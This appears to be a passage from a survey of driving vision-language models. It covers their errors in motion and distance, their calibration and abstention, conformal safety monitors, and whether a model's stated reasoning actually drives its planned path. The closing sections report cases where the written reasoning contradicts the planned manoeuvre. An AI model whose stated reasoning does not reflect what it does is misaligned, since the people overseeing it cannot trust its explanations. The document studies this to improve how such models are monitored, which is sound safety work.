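The clearest error is misjudging which way a car is moving. In *Mind the Temporal Gap*, Sreeram, Aasi and colleagues (2026) tested six open video models from 2024 and 2025 on 1,200 clips from the driving simulator CARLA. The clips show a car from outside as it drives forwards or backwards, turns left or right, or speeds up or slows down, with 200 clips for each motion. When asked whether the car was driving forwards or backwards, all six models answered "forward" for every clip. They also scored exactly 50% on 20 real clips filmed from inside a car.

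The models were similarly biased when distinguishing left turns from right turns. Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL answered "left" every time. InternVL 3.5 reached 67% accuracy, but it got 95% of the right turns correct and only 39% of the left turns.

The models' visual features seem to contain the missing information. Sreeram and colleagues trained a small classifier on the features that Qwen3-VL passes to its language model, and it told forward from backward in 97.5% of 80 new clips. Fine-tuning on 320 clips brought all six models to 100%. If so, the fault lies in how the language model uses the features, probably because cars in its training data hardly ever reverse, though this is conjecture. The researchers did not test single frames or shuffled ones, so the classifier may have picked up a difference in how the simulated scenes look, such as where the parked car stands, without detecting any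 motion.

Reversing is rare on the road but common in car parks and driveways, where a model that assumes forward motion would misread a car backing out in front of it. Ordinary turns are also difficult for the models. In *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?*, Brusnicki, Piccinini and Betz (2026) tested more than 25 models, released between 2024 and mid-2025, on about 2,600 scenarios from the driving dataset CoVLA. The models' F1 scores for identifying whether the ego vehicle was going straight, left or right ranged from 0.08 to 0.33, compared with 0.27 to 0.58 for eight people.

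### Distance and position

Models are better at locating objects in an image than at estimating how far away they are. *Unlocking Dense Metric Depth Estimation in VLMs* (2026) reports a test in which models estimate the depth of a single pixel marked by an arrow. GPT-5.5 scored 0.41 on average and Qwen3-VL-32B scored 0.21, with outdoor driving scenes among the worst. The score is $\delta_1$, usually defined as the share of estimates within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth, so for a car 40 metres away, any estimate between 32 and 50 metres would pass. Even models with extra spatial training did worse than a baseline that gives the same depth every time.

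Part of the difficulty is geometric. On a flat road, the point where a car's wheels meet the ground appears

$$y = \frac{f h}{d}$$

pixels below the horizon, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $h$ the height of the camera and $d$ the distance. In a 448-pixel frame that spans 60 degrees, $f$ is about 388. With the camera 1.5 metres above the road, the wheels of a car 40 metres away are 14.5 pixels below the horizon, and those of a car 50 metres away are 11.6 pixels below it. Ten metres of road take up three pixels, a fraction of one 14-pixel patch. A model that represents the far part of the road with very few visual tokens may lose the difference, although this explanation is also conjecture.

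The small number of tokens cannot fully explain these errors, because a single picture doesn't fix the scale of a scene. A small object nearby and a large one far away can look the same. To choose between them, a model needs a depth sensor, a second viewpoint or an assumption about size. *DM-KG* (2026) suggests that models estimate distance as if every object were the typical size for its kind, which would make a child seem further away than an adult in the same spot. The evidence for that explanation is weak. GPT-5.4 and a method that added depth estimated by software from the image both got 56.3% of the distance questions right, and those estimates contain errors of their own.

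Another possible shortcut is to treat whatever is higher in the picture as further away. This works for cars on a flat road but fails for a car on a hill or a sign overhead. *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) sets out a test for this shortcut, using rendered images of two objects at different distances from the camera. The further object is higher in some images and lower in others. A model that relies on height will score much better on the images where the further object is higher.

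Left and right also depend on whose viewpoint the question takes. In one failure case from *WaymoQA* (2025), a model trained for the paper correctly spots a person and a dog beside a parked vehicle and advises waiting. It then puts an oncoming blue car on the wrong side of a white one, because it reads "left" from the ego vehicle's viewpoint when the description uses the other vehicle's. Its plan for dealing with both risks is therefore unsafe, even though it described most of the scene correctly.

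### Change over time

The models in Brusnicki and colleagues' test did worst on speed and acceleration. Their F1 scores were 0.73 to 0.91 for whether the car was moving, stopping or stopped, but 0.07 to 0.25 for acceleration. People scored only 0.27 to 0.40 on acceleration, which suggests that the questions or labels are part of the problem. The labels come from written captions, and the difference between "high" and "very high" speed is hard to see in a few still frames.

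Using three or four frames instead of one improved accuracy by a relative 31.5%, but adding more frames did not improve it further. Accuracy was 59.2% with frames one second apart and 50.7% with frames 200 milliseconds apart. Brusnicki and colleagues suggest this is because closely spaced frames are nearly identical.

The camera geometry supports this. In the same 448-pixel frame, a car 1.8 metres wide and 40 metres ahead is 17.5 pixels wide. If the gap closes at 10 metres per second, the car is 18.4 pixels wide after 200 milliseconds and 23.3 pixels wide after a second. The longer interval makes the change visible but delays the driving system's response. Four frames taken one second apart span three seconds, and if a car began braking half a second before the last frame, only that frame shows the effect.

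Newer and larger models still have difficulty with motion. *Can MLLMs Reason over Surround-View Driving Videos?* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models with 4,303 questions on five-second videos from six cameras, arranged in a grid. GPT-5.5 scored 86.8 out of 100 on the ego vehicle's motion, close to the human score of 88.8. It scored 61.2 on tracking other objects, where people scored 90.1, and 62.3 on relative motion, where people scored 87.5. Over the four kinds of motion question, GPT-5.5 averaged 68.9, the highest of any model, while people averaged 86.7. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 66.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 64.7.

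Another test casts doubt on whether the leading models used all six cameras. When Liu and colleagues gave the models only the front camera's images, GPT-5.5's overall score fell from 80.1 to 78.8, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 78.3 to 78.4. Qwen2.5-VL-72B lost 17 points, so the other cameras do provide useful information. GPT-5.5 may be better at inferring the rest of the scene from the front view. Either way, its high score is poor evidence that it can track a car approaching from behind.

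Driving also requires anticipation. In *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs*, Chang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed models five seconds of video and asked 2,700 human-written questions about what would be true between 1 and 12 seconds later. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 59.1% at one second to 31.6% at twelve, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's fell from 61.9% to 40.7%. Some decline is unavoidable because nobody can know exactly what a street will look like in twelve seconds.

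When shown the actual future image, GPT-4o scored 66.1% and LLaVA-Video scored 58.1%. When the models had to predict four seconds ahead, LLaVA-Video led by 46.5% to 41.1%. LLaVA-Video may predict better because it takes video as well as images, but the two models differ in many other ways.

### Hazards

A model can recognise objects well but judge poorly whether they are dangerous. On the junction photographs, the six models in Gangisetty and colleagues' study scored between 78.3% and 87.0% on perception questions, such as whether a pedestrian is visible. Their scores on hazard questions ranged from 34.0% for Moondream to 80.9% for InternVL3. Moondream, PaliGemma (38.1%) and SmolVLM (47.7%) all scored below the 50% expected from a coin flip.

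Gangisetty and colleagues conclude that the models perceive the scene but cannot work out what it means for the driver. The models' explanations for wrong answers fit this account, as they often gave general safety advice or cited hazards that were not in the picture, such as a wet road. However, a score well below 50% on yes-or-no questions means that a model's answers consistently contradict the labels, and some of these labels come from rules that people might also dispute. InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL were almost equal on perception, at 86.7% and 87.0%, but 24 points apart on hazards. The higher-scoring model may have better judgement, or its threshold for danger may happen to match the labelling rule.

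On the weather photographs, LLaVA-OneVision, InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL all did slightly better on hazards than on perception, so these results give less support to the idea that judging a scene is harder than seeing it.

Frontier models match people on the risk questions in the surround-view test. GPT-5.5 scored 92.0 and Gemini 3 Pro 95.1, compared with 92.3 for people. But Qwen3.5-27B and MiMo-Embodied-7B both scored exactly 81.2, as did three models given only the front camera. Liu and colleagues don't discuss the repeated score, but it suggests that these models each gave the same answer to nearly every risk question. If so, the informative part of GPT-5.5's score is the roughly 11 points above 81.2.

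### Negated and reworded questions

Gangisetty and colleagues wrote two paraphrases of each question and one negated version, which reverses the right answer. Accuracy on the negated weather questions ranged from 36.6% to 73.4%, and five of the six models scored near or below 50%.

A score near 50% may come from ignoring the word "not" rather than from guessing. A model that ignored "not" entirely would give the same answer to both versions of a question, so an accuracy of $A$ on the original questions would become $1-A$ on the negated ones.

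| Model | Original questions | Expected if "not" has no effect | Actual negated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moondream | 60.1% | 39.9% | 36.6% |
| PaliGemma | 66.7% | 33.3% | 48.6% |
| SmolVLM | 66.7% | 33.3% | 43.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 78.3% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| InternVL3 | 75.8% | 24.2% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 76.2% | 23.8% | 73.4% |

Moondream's score is close to what it would get by ignoring the word. Qwen2.5-VL handled nearly all the negations, and the other four fall between. Suppose a model takes account of "not" in a share $s$ of the questions and is otherwise as accurate as before. Its negated score is then

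$$N = sA + (1-s)(1-A).$$

This gives an $s$ of about 40% for LLaVA-OneVision and about 54% for InternVL3. These rough estimates suggest that both models often answered the opposite question correctly.

Even Qwen2.5-VL scored only 56.8% on the nuScenes questions with negation, so its success on the weather questions did not carry over. These errors are partly due to an ambiguity in English. Asked "Should the driver not overtake here?", a person might say "no" to mean that the driver shouldn't, and the scoring program would mark that as wrong. The models could answer only yes or no, so they could not clarify what they meant. Test designers can avoid the problem by having the model choose between "overtake" and "stay behind".

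When questions were paraphrased, the models' answers were more consistent on the weather questions (78.5% to 87.1%) than on the nuScenes questions (55.3% to 61.1%). An answer about where a vehicle is or what it will do next may therefore depend on how the question is worded.

The order of the answer options also affects accuracy. Chang and colleagues gave models the relevant image and a question with four options, then repeated the question with the options shuffled. They counted an answer as correct only if the model got it right in every round. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 76.2% in a single round to 66.1%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 79.1% to 69.1%, and the older CogVLM's from 53.1% to 29.3%.

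Chang and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to random guessing in one passage and to sensitivity to option order in another. If a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest, it scores $k + (1-k)/4$ in one round and $k + (1-k)/256$ over four. GPT-4o's one-round score of 76.2% implies a $k$ of about 68% and a four-round score of 68.4%, slightly above its actual score. The same calculation predicts 37.7% for CogVLM, well above its actual 29.3%. Guessing could thus account for most of GPT-4o's fall but not all of CogVLM's. A model that chose the first option whenever it was unsure would produce the same totals as one that guessed at random, so telling the two apart requires repeating the question without shuffling.

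### Model size and driving-specific training

Newer closed models make fewer motion errors. In the surround-view test, the average motion score rose from 54.1 for GPT-4o to 66.6 for GPT-5 and 68.9 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI does not publish the sizes of these models, so the improvement may come from training, size or both. The effect of size is easier to isolate by comparing open models from the same family.

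| Model | Motion | Risk | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86.7 | 92.3 | 95.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.9 | 92.0 | 94.0 |
| InternVL3-78B | 59.0 | 78.9 | 97.2 |
| InternVL3-38B | 59.6 | 85.6 | 98.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 52.4 | 88.9 | 97.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53.7 | 91.1 | 98.3 |
| Video-R1-7B | 67.8 | 74.2 | 93.9 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 34.0 | 76.5 | 95.9 |
| ReCogDrive-VLM-8B | 28.8 | 86.7 | 97.8 |

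Doubling the number of parameters did not help InternVL3 or Qwen2.5-VL on any of these three measures. Distance errors seem just as hard to fix with larger models. In *CityToolVQA* (2026), which uses low-altitude aerial views of cities, Qwen3.6-27B correctly answered 56.1% of questions about clock direction ("at two o'clock") but only 7.3% of those about the distance between objects. Larger models did somewhat better on direction but remained weak on distance. On questions about distance from the camera, a fine-tuned model that could call external tools scored 65.7%, compared with 18.1% for InternVL3.5-38B. Aerial views differ from road scenes, but the result suggests that measured depth, which many cars already get from lidar or radar, will help more than a larger language model.

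Training for driving has mixed effects. ReCogDrive, a driving model, and Cosmos-Reason2, NVIDIA's model for reasoning about the physical world, scored above 95 on planning questions and below 35 on motion questions. Liu and colleagues infer that such models answer planning questions from general driving knowledge, much as other models do when given a blank image. The planning questions are also easy, since most of the open models in the table outscored people on them.

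Video-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason about video in general, came within about a point of GPT-5.5 on motion. Training on video may therefore matter more than model size or driving data. However, the same score of 73.4 appears in three columns of Video-R1's results, so the table may contain a copying error.

The fine-tuning on forward and backward clips suggests that training works better when it targets a particular error. Chang and colleagues had a model describe real future frames, then trained a copy to produce those descriptions from the preceding five seconds alone. Accuracy for predictions twelve seconds ahead rose from 38.1% to 43.6%, but barely changed at one second. When the model could see the image in question, its single-round accuracy fell slightly, from 73.5% to 72.3%. The method needs no human labels, but the copy also learns any mistakes in the original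 model's descriptions.

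## Whether a model's confidence shows when it is wrong

A car can slow down or turn to another sensor when its vision-language model (VLM) is wrong, but only if something signals that the answer is doubtful. That signal can come from outside the model. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a design for ships in which a VLM chooses an emergency manoeuvre only after a separate detector raises an alert. But a detector that looks for fog or a dirty lens would not flag a sharp picture, and VLMs make many of their errors on sharp pictures. For those errors, the car depends on the model's own confidence, which has to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

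Confidence can mean either the probability a model assigns to its answer or the figure it gives when asked how confident it is. The two can disagree, so it matters which one a test measures.

### Three measures of confidence

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy. The tester sorts $n$ answers into bins by confidence. For each bin $m$, which holds $n_m$ answers, the tester takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and then averages the gaps:

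$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\lvert \mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m \rvert .$$

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ in each answer and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} (c_i - o_i)^2 .$$

Lower is better for both. The third measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores 0.5 on average.

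Suppose a model always reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives every answer the same confidence, which therefore can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. A second model is also right 60% of the time, but reports 90% confidence when it is right and 80% when it is wrong. Its ECE is 0.38, and its Brier score of 0.262 is slightly worse than the first model's 0.24. But its AUROC is 1, and a car that rejected every answer below 85% confidence would catch all of the model's errors.

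Developers can often correct the second model's confidence by rescaling it. One method, Platt scaling, fits a curve to past successes and failures. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) applies it to robots. Rescaling can't help the first model, because its right and wrong answers have the same confidence score.

### Confidence under glare, fog and blur

Mammen and colleagues report all three measures for their five models, on clean images and under the same four corruptions. Besides DrivingVQA and NuScenes-QA-mini, they used two sets of spatial questions. In STRIDE-QA Bench, the model gives distances and headings, and an answer is correct only if the distance is within 25% of the true value and the heading is within 10 degrees. Open Spatial Reasoning has only 50 questions, too few to rank the models.

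The AUROC figures come from a separate score called VAUQ, which combines the spread of the model's probabilities over possible outputs with an estimate of how much the important parts of the image contributed. The ECE and AUROC figures therefore describe different signals from the same model. On NuScenes-QA-mini, glare changed them as follows, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | ECE, clean | ECE, glare | AUROC, clean | AUROC, glare |
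|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 49.5 | 63.4 | 67.0 | 60.0 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 54.7 | 63.3 | 63.5 | 55.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 29.5 | 40.4 | 64.7 | 52.1 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 19.1 | 21.9 | 51.7 | 55.2 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 23.8 | 22.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 |

Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 42.1% with clean images to 29.5% with glare, but its estimated average confidence hardly changed, from about 92% to 93%. The estimate adds the model's ECE to its accuracy, which assumes that it is overconfident in every bin. Its Brier scores of 47.5 with clean images and 60.0 with glare fit the estimate. The same calculation gives Gemma4-E4B an average confidence of about 93% in both conditions.

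Under glare, DriveFusionQA-4B's AUROC fell from 61.6 to 54.9, meaning its uncertainty score became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy rose slightly and its ECE improved, so glare would appear to have helped if only those two were measured.

Even the best AUROC in the table is too low for confidence to be a useful warning of errors. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 90% of the errors also rejects about 75% of the right answers at an AUROC of 67.0, and about 87% at 54.9.

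Alpamayo 1.5 had the highest accuracy and the lowest ECE on clean images, but its AUROC was close to chance. On DrivingVQA, no model's AUROC was above 57.3 in any condition. DriveFusionQA-4B had the lowest ECE of the five models there on clean images (13.5) but an AUROC of 49.0, which makes it similar to the constant model in the example. On STRIDE-QA Bench, LLaVA-OneVision-7B's AUROC was between 33.6 and 41.0, so it tended to give higher confidence to its wrong answers than to its right ones.

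A model that always reports its own accuracy $A$ as its confidence gets a Brier score of $A(1-A)$. For Qwen3.5-9B on NuScenes-QA-mini, that would be 24.4 on the scale used for the reported scores, about half its actual score. With clean images, all five models scored worse on all four question sets than they would have with this constant confidence.

These models are small, but overconfidence also appears in larger commercial models, at least those of 2025. *VMMU* (2025) reports an ECE of 48.2 for GPT-4.1 on a Vietnamese test of reasoning about images and text, and 17.7 for o3, which reasons before it answers.

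### Re-weighting the image

Mammen and colleagues also tried a remedy called Visual Evidence Augmentation, which needs no retraining. It uses the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the input counts, to find the relevant regions of the image and give them more influence.

Alpamayo 1.5 gained the most accuracy, 6.7 to 7.8 points on DrivingVQA and 3.2 to 8.5 on NuScenes-QA-mini. Qwen3.5-9B recovered 5.4 of the 12.6 points it had lost to glare. But LLaVA-OneVision-7B lost accuracy in every condition on NuScenes-QA-mini, as did Alpamayo 1.5 on STRIDE-QA Bench. Mammen and colleagues say Alpamayo 1.5 lost accuracy there because the method adds no information about motion. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3.5-9B gained 5.5 to 8.6 points on the same questions.

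Higher accuracy did not reliably come with better confidence measures. On DrivingVQA, Alpamayo 1.5 became more accurate, but all three of its confidence measures got worse. DriveFusionQA-4B gained little accuracy, but its confidence measures generally improved. The method usually added less than a second per question, but about three seconds for DriveFusionQA-4B on STRIDE-QA Bench, enough time for a car at 50 km/h to travel 42 metres.

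### Recognising fog and answering anyway

A model that answers confidently in fog may not have detected the fog. Xie and colleagues checked this with two tests on DriveBench.

In one test, Xie and colleagues named the corruption in the question, for example by asking about important objects on a "snowy day". GPT-4o's accuracy fell under 14 of the 15 corruptions, by up to 14.3 points, and LLaVA-NeXT's fell by an average of 19.6 points. Some replies now described the image as too damaged to show how an object was moving. The researchers conclude that the models can detect corruption to some extent but rarely mention it without a prompt.

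Admissions of doubt probably explain only part of the drop in accuracy. In fog, Qwen2-VL-72B's accuracy fell 9.5 points, from 59.5% to exactly 50%, the score for answering "Going ahead" every time. The mention of fog may have pushed it towards its default answer. Naming the fault sometimes raised accuracy, by 11.0 points for Qwen2-VL-72B when frames were missing and by 17.9 points for Phi-3 when the images had bit errors.

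The other test was to ask the models directly what was wrong with the image. Qwen2-VL-7B identified the weather corruptions 76.7% of the time, LLaVA-1.5-7B 69.7% and GPT-4o 57.2%. DriveLM-Agent, one of the two driving models, identified them only 21.2% of the time. Transmission damage was harder to identify. GPT-4o did so 36.8% of the time and LLaVA-1.5-7B 10.2%.

LLaVA-1.5-7B could therefore usually name the weather, yet it answered "Going ahead" to the questions about movement under every corruption. Both results are possible because the model computes a new set of probabilities, $p(y \mid v, q, e)$, for each question. The visual tokens $v$ contain information about the haze in both cases, and the haze determines the answer when the question $q$ is about what is wrong with the picture. For a question about which way a car is moving, with three directions to choose from, the haze matters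 only if the model has learned in training that poor visibility makes the direction uncertain. Ordinary question-answering data probably teaches this badly, since nearly every question in it has a definite answer.

The language prior can then give "Going ahead" a high probability in any weather. That probability measures how strongly the model favours one answer over the others, and it can be high even if the image had no effect on the answer.

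Research outside driving supports parts of this explanation. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tests two small models on degraded photographs of food and concludes that their internal confidence reflects their errors but their stated confidence does not. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026), replacing the model's description of its visual input often hardly changed its stated confidence, and training for better calibration did not fix this. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces stated overconfidence in text-only models to a small group of internal components that do not respond to whether the answer is correct. Whether driving models have similar components is an open question.

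For a car, it also matters whether confidence falls before accuracy does as fog thickens. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) sets out a way to measure this by adding fog to everyday photographs, according to estimated distance, at eight levels of visibility. The method then finds the visibility at which accuracy has fallen halfway, and does the same for confidence and for the rate of abstaining. The "blind-spot width" is the logarithm of the ratio between the two visibilities. The same design should work on driving footage, where lidar could supply the distances.

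### Abstaining when the evidence is missing

A system can also abstain, giving no answer when its confidence is below a threshold. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and risk, its average error on those questions.

*Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) directly tests whether models abstain when they lack the evidence to answer. Its benchmark, DriveAnswer, has 20,151 questions about nuScenes scenes. Each question comes once with the camera images needed to answer it and once with some of that evidence missing, so the model should abstain. For a question about whether a pedestrian is moving, the full version has several frames and the reduced version has one. In about 60% of the reduced versions, every object in the question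 is still visible.

The main test used 2,830 such pairs and five models without extra training.

| Model | Correct with full evidence | Abstains when evidence is missing | Abstains with full evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 67.3% | 69.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.8% | 49.3% | 11.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 55.4% | 44.1% | 13.2% |
| Molmo2-ER | 53.6% | 41.0% | 17.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 39.5% | 29.3% | 6.6% |

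Gemma-4-12B abstained on about seven in ten questions that it lacked the evidence to answer, and on about one in fifteen that it had the evidence to answer. The other four models were worse at detecting missing evidence. Missing evidence about motion was particularly hard to detect. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 83.2% of the motion questions correctly when given several frames, but abstained on only 1.7% of them when given a single frame. DriveBench also asks about motion from single frames and expects an answer.

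A separate group of questions was about whether the car should proceed, slow down or stop. On the reduced versions, LLaVA-OneVision-7B abstained 2.5% of the time and the other four models never did. This result is harder to apply to a real car, because the full versions include frames recorded after the decision and because a car has to do something even when its evidence is poor.

When Nguyen and colleagues removed all the images, Gemma-4-12B abstained on 96.4% of the questions it should have been able to answer with them. It abstains much less reliably when only the image it needs is missing. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) compared answered and refused questions in three general-purpose models and found broadly similar levels of uncertainty in the output probabilities, so low confidence may not be what triggers a refusal.

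Training made a large difference when Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models on 13,215 pairs from other scenes. Gemma-4-12B then answered only 0.4% of the questions whose evidence was missing and needlessly refused 2.8% of the others. For Qwen3-VL-8B, both figures were 1.7%. Accuracy with full evidence rose to 81.5% and 84.2%, respectively.

However, the models may have learned to abstain by counting images. Each image comes with a camera name and time label, which show how many views and moments the input includes. After training, Gemma-4-12B abstained on every reduced question in four of the six groups, the ones where the reduced version drops whole frames or camera views. The test without images doesn't rule out this shortcut because it used the untrained Gemma-4-12B. DriveAnswer also contains no artificially degraded images. A model that had learned to count images would keep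 answering in fog, because no frames would be missing.

### The price of catching more errors

A VLM can also check a planned path before the car follows it. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), Marques, Fang and colleagues drew the path on the front camera image and asked two models whether it was safe. In the CARLA simulator, Qwen3-VL-8B flagged 4.6% of the frames in which following the path for 2.5 seconds led to a collision, and NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2-8B flagged 39.1%.

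To catch more of them, the researchers used conformal prediction, which sets the alarm threshold from labelled examples. In its simplest form, the tester collects $n$ paths that ended in a collision and gives each a score of $1-\hat{p}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the model's probability that the path is unsafe. The threshold is the score in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

when the scores run from lowest to highest. With 856 unsafe examples and an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$ of 10%, $k$ is 772. The monitor raises an alarm for any new path whose score is no higher than the threshold. It will then catch at least 90% of unsafe paths on average, provided that the new paths come from the same mix of situations as the examples.

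Marques and colleagues gave more weight to examples that resembled the current scene. They also replaced the model's answer probability with the output of a small classifier trained on the model's internal state just before it answers. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B show how false alarms increase.

| Alarm rule | Collision frames flagged | Safe frames flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer | 4.6% | 0.3% |
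| More cautious use of the same probabilities | 20.1% | 2.1% |
| Method with one threshold for safe and unsafe examples | 70.9% | 15.4% |
| Method without weighting by similar scenes | 77.5% | 27.7% |
| Full method | 89.6% | 51.8% |
| Full method without the classifier | 99.2% | 95.6% |

Without the classifier, the monitor flagged nearly everything, so the model's answer probabilities were almost useless for monitoring. Its internal state evidently held more information about danger than its answers did. The classifier that distinguished forward from backward motion in the earlier CARLA clips also suggests that the internal state holds information missing from the answers.

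The full method still stops too often. Only a quarter of its alarms were correct, even though about 16% of the test frames led to a collision. If one path in 10,000 were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, about one alarm in 5,800 would be correct. The false alarm rate might be lower on quiet roads, since the test scenes featured hard braking, pedestrians in the road and walls across it. The 90% target is also uncertain, because all 40,455 frames come from 90 simulated drives, and Marques and colleagues acknowledge that the statistical assumption behind the guarantee may not hold.

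Outside driving, strict guarantees also force models to withhold many answers. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) reports that keeping unsupported claims about images below 5% meant withholding 82% of all claims. The paper instead lets the model gather more visual evidence before abstaining. A car could do something similar by slowing down and waiting for the next few frames.

For models that output movements, a warning also has to come early enough to act on. The closest evidence is from robots. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) found that averaging uncertainty over a whole task hides short spikes at difficult moments. On one set of tasks, a method that focused on those moments raised the AUROC for predicting failure from 0.845 to 0.936. In *LM-X* (2026), with false alarms allowed in 10% of successful runs, warnings came an average of 1.54 seconds before a failure. A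 car braking hard from 50 km/h takes about two seconds to stop, so a warning that late would often reduce the force of a collision without preventing it.

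## Whether the stated reasoning determines the planned path

Some driving models state a reason before they plan a path. A reason such as "stop for the officer" gives engineers more to examine than a confidence score does, because it includes both a decision and its supposed cause. But it explains the car's behavior only if the planned path depends on the stated reason.

The text and the path can match even if the text has no effect on the path. In the junction scene, for example, detecting the officer might separately cause the model to write "stop" and to plan a path that brakes. To find out whether the text affects the path, a tester has to change only the text and see whether the path changes. If the path stays the same, engineers have no reason to expect that correcting the model's stated reasoning will improve its driving.

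### How text can reach the path

A vision-language-action model (VLA) that reasons in words first generates a text $r$ and then a path $a$. With $v$, $q$ and $e$ again standing for the visual tokens, the question or instruction and the ego status,

$$p(r, a \mid v, q, e) = p(r \mid v, q, e)\; p(a \mid r, v, q, e).$$

The path may depend on $r$, but the planner can also use $v$, $q$ and $e$ directly, so training can produce a planner that hardly uses the text. How much the planner uses the text also depends on how developers connect the two parts.

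AutoVLA, a research model built on Qwen2.5-VL, writes its reasoning and then generates tokens that represent short movements of the car, with the reasoning in context for every movement token. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models write one sentence that gives a manoeuvre and its cause. A separate diffusion network, the action expert, then generates the path from the language model's internal state, which carries information from both the sentence and the images.

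ORION, another research model, reasons through a series of questions and answers. Its planner receives a single vector, called a planning token, and not the text itself, so the text can affect the path only as far as that vector reflects it. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested these designs. They left out another model, OmniDrive, because its planning component doesn't use the reasoning at all, so editing the text could not change the path.

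### Training with and without reasoning

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai et al., 2025) compared models trained on different parts of the same data. Its dataset, DriveMind, has about 50,000 samples from nuPlan, a collection of recorded drives. Each sample contains camera images; a text description of the car's state, recent path and route; a passage of reasoning; and the path the human driver took. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning after receiving the labelled scene and the driver's future path, so the reasoning in the training data explains decisions the driver had already made.

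Song and colleagues trained most versions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and tested them on 2,800 scenarios. The table gives nuPlan's planning scores, where higher is better, and the collision rate for three-second paths. Other traffic did not react to the car in the closed-loop test.

| What the model had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, car's state and route, reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 | 2.15% |
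| Images, car's state and route | 92.58 | 92.60 | 2.55% |
| Car's state and route only | 92.92 | 92.54 | 2.45% |
| Images, reasoning, state and route without past path | 82.82 | 87.93 | 5.09% |
| Images and reasoning only | 54.56 | 79.19 | 6.58% |

Removing the reasoning, or both the reasoning and the images, made almost no difference. The gap in collisions between the first two rows is about 11 scenarios, which could be due to chance. Removing the car's state, recent path and route did far more harm. Song and colleagues therefore propose the reasoning-planning decoupling hypothesis, which is that current training produces planners that rely mainly on this text input, with the reasoning as a by-product that has little effect on the path.

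They also edited a trained model's reasoning directly, replacing the decision in its text with an incompatible one from another scenario, and then let the model go on to generate the path. The open-loop score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39 and the closed-loop score from 92.38 to 92.17. Manalu and colleagues describe the earlier evidence as comparisons between separately trained models, but this test intervenes on a single model and is the most direct support for the hypothesis.

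Another test mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent path, so that a merge from the left looked like one from the right. The planned manoeuvre switched sides, but the written reasoning still supported the original direction. Song and colleagues report this contradiction in every output they checked by hand. GPT-4o, which they prompted without any training, behaved similarly. When they added a false sideways speed equal to 10% of the car's speed, the end of its planned path moved by 2.55 metres on average, although its description of the scene remained correct.

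The attention weights are weaker evidence that the model ignored its reasoning. In the final layer, 27.0% of the path tokens' attention went to the car's state and route, 19.4% to the reasoning and 1.8% to the images. The reasoning's share was not small, and attention doesn't measure how much an input changes the output.

The experiments also lack a version with images but no reasoning, car state or route. Without it, the results don't show whether reasoning helps when the model can't rely on the car's state and route, which is when reasoning would help most. In ordinary traffic, the car's speed and recent path predict most of its motion over the next three seconds. This ego-status shortcut makes many driving scores less informative.

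### Changing the meaning of the text

Manalu and colleagues tested four released models: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5. They recorded the text and path that each model produced, edited the text and fed it back in. The model then planned again with the same images, ego status and random seed. One edit swapped "left" and "right" in "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side."

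Any change of wording might disturb a model slightly, so they also measured the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning. If $a_{\text{self}}$ is the path from the original text, $a_T$ the path after edit $T$ and $a_{\text{para}}$ the path after the paraphrase, the effect of the edit in one scene is

$$\Delta_T = D(a_T, a_{\text{self}}) - D(a_{\text{para}}, a_{\text{self}}),$$

where $D$ is the average displacement error (ADE) between the two paths. No human path enters the formula, so a large value means that the plan changed, for better or worse.

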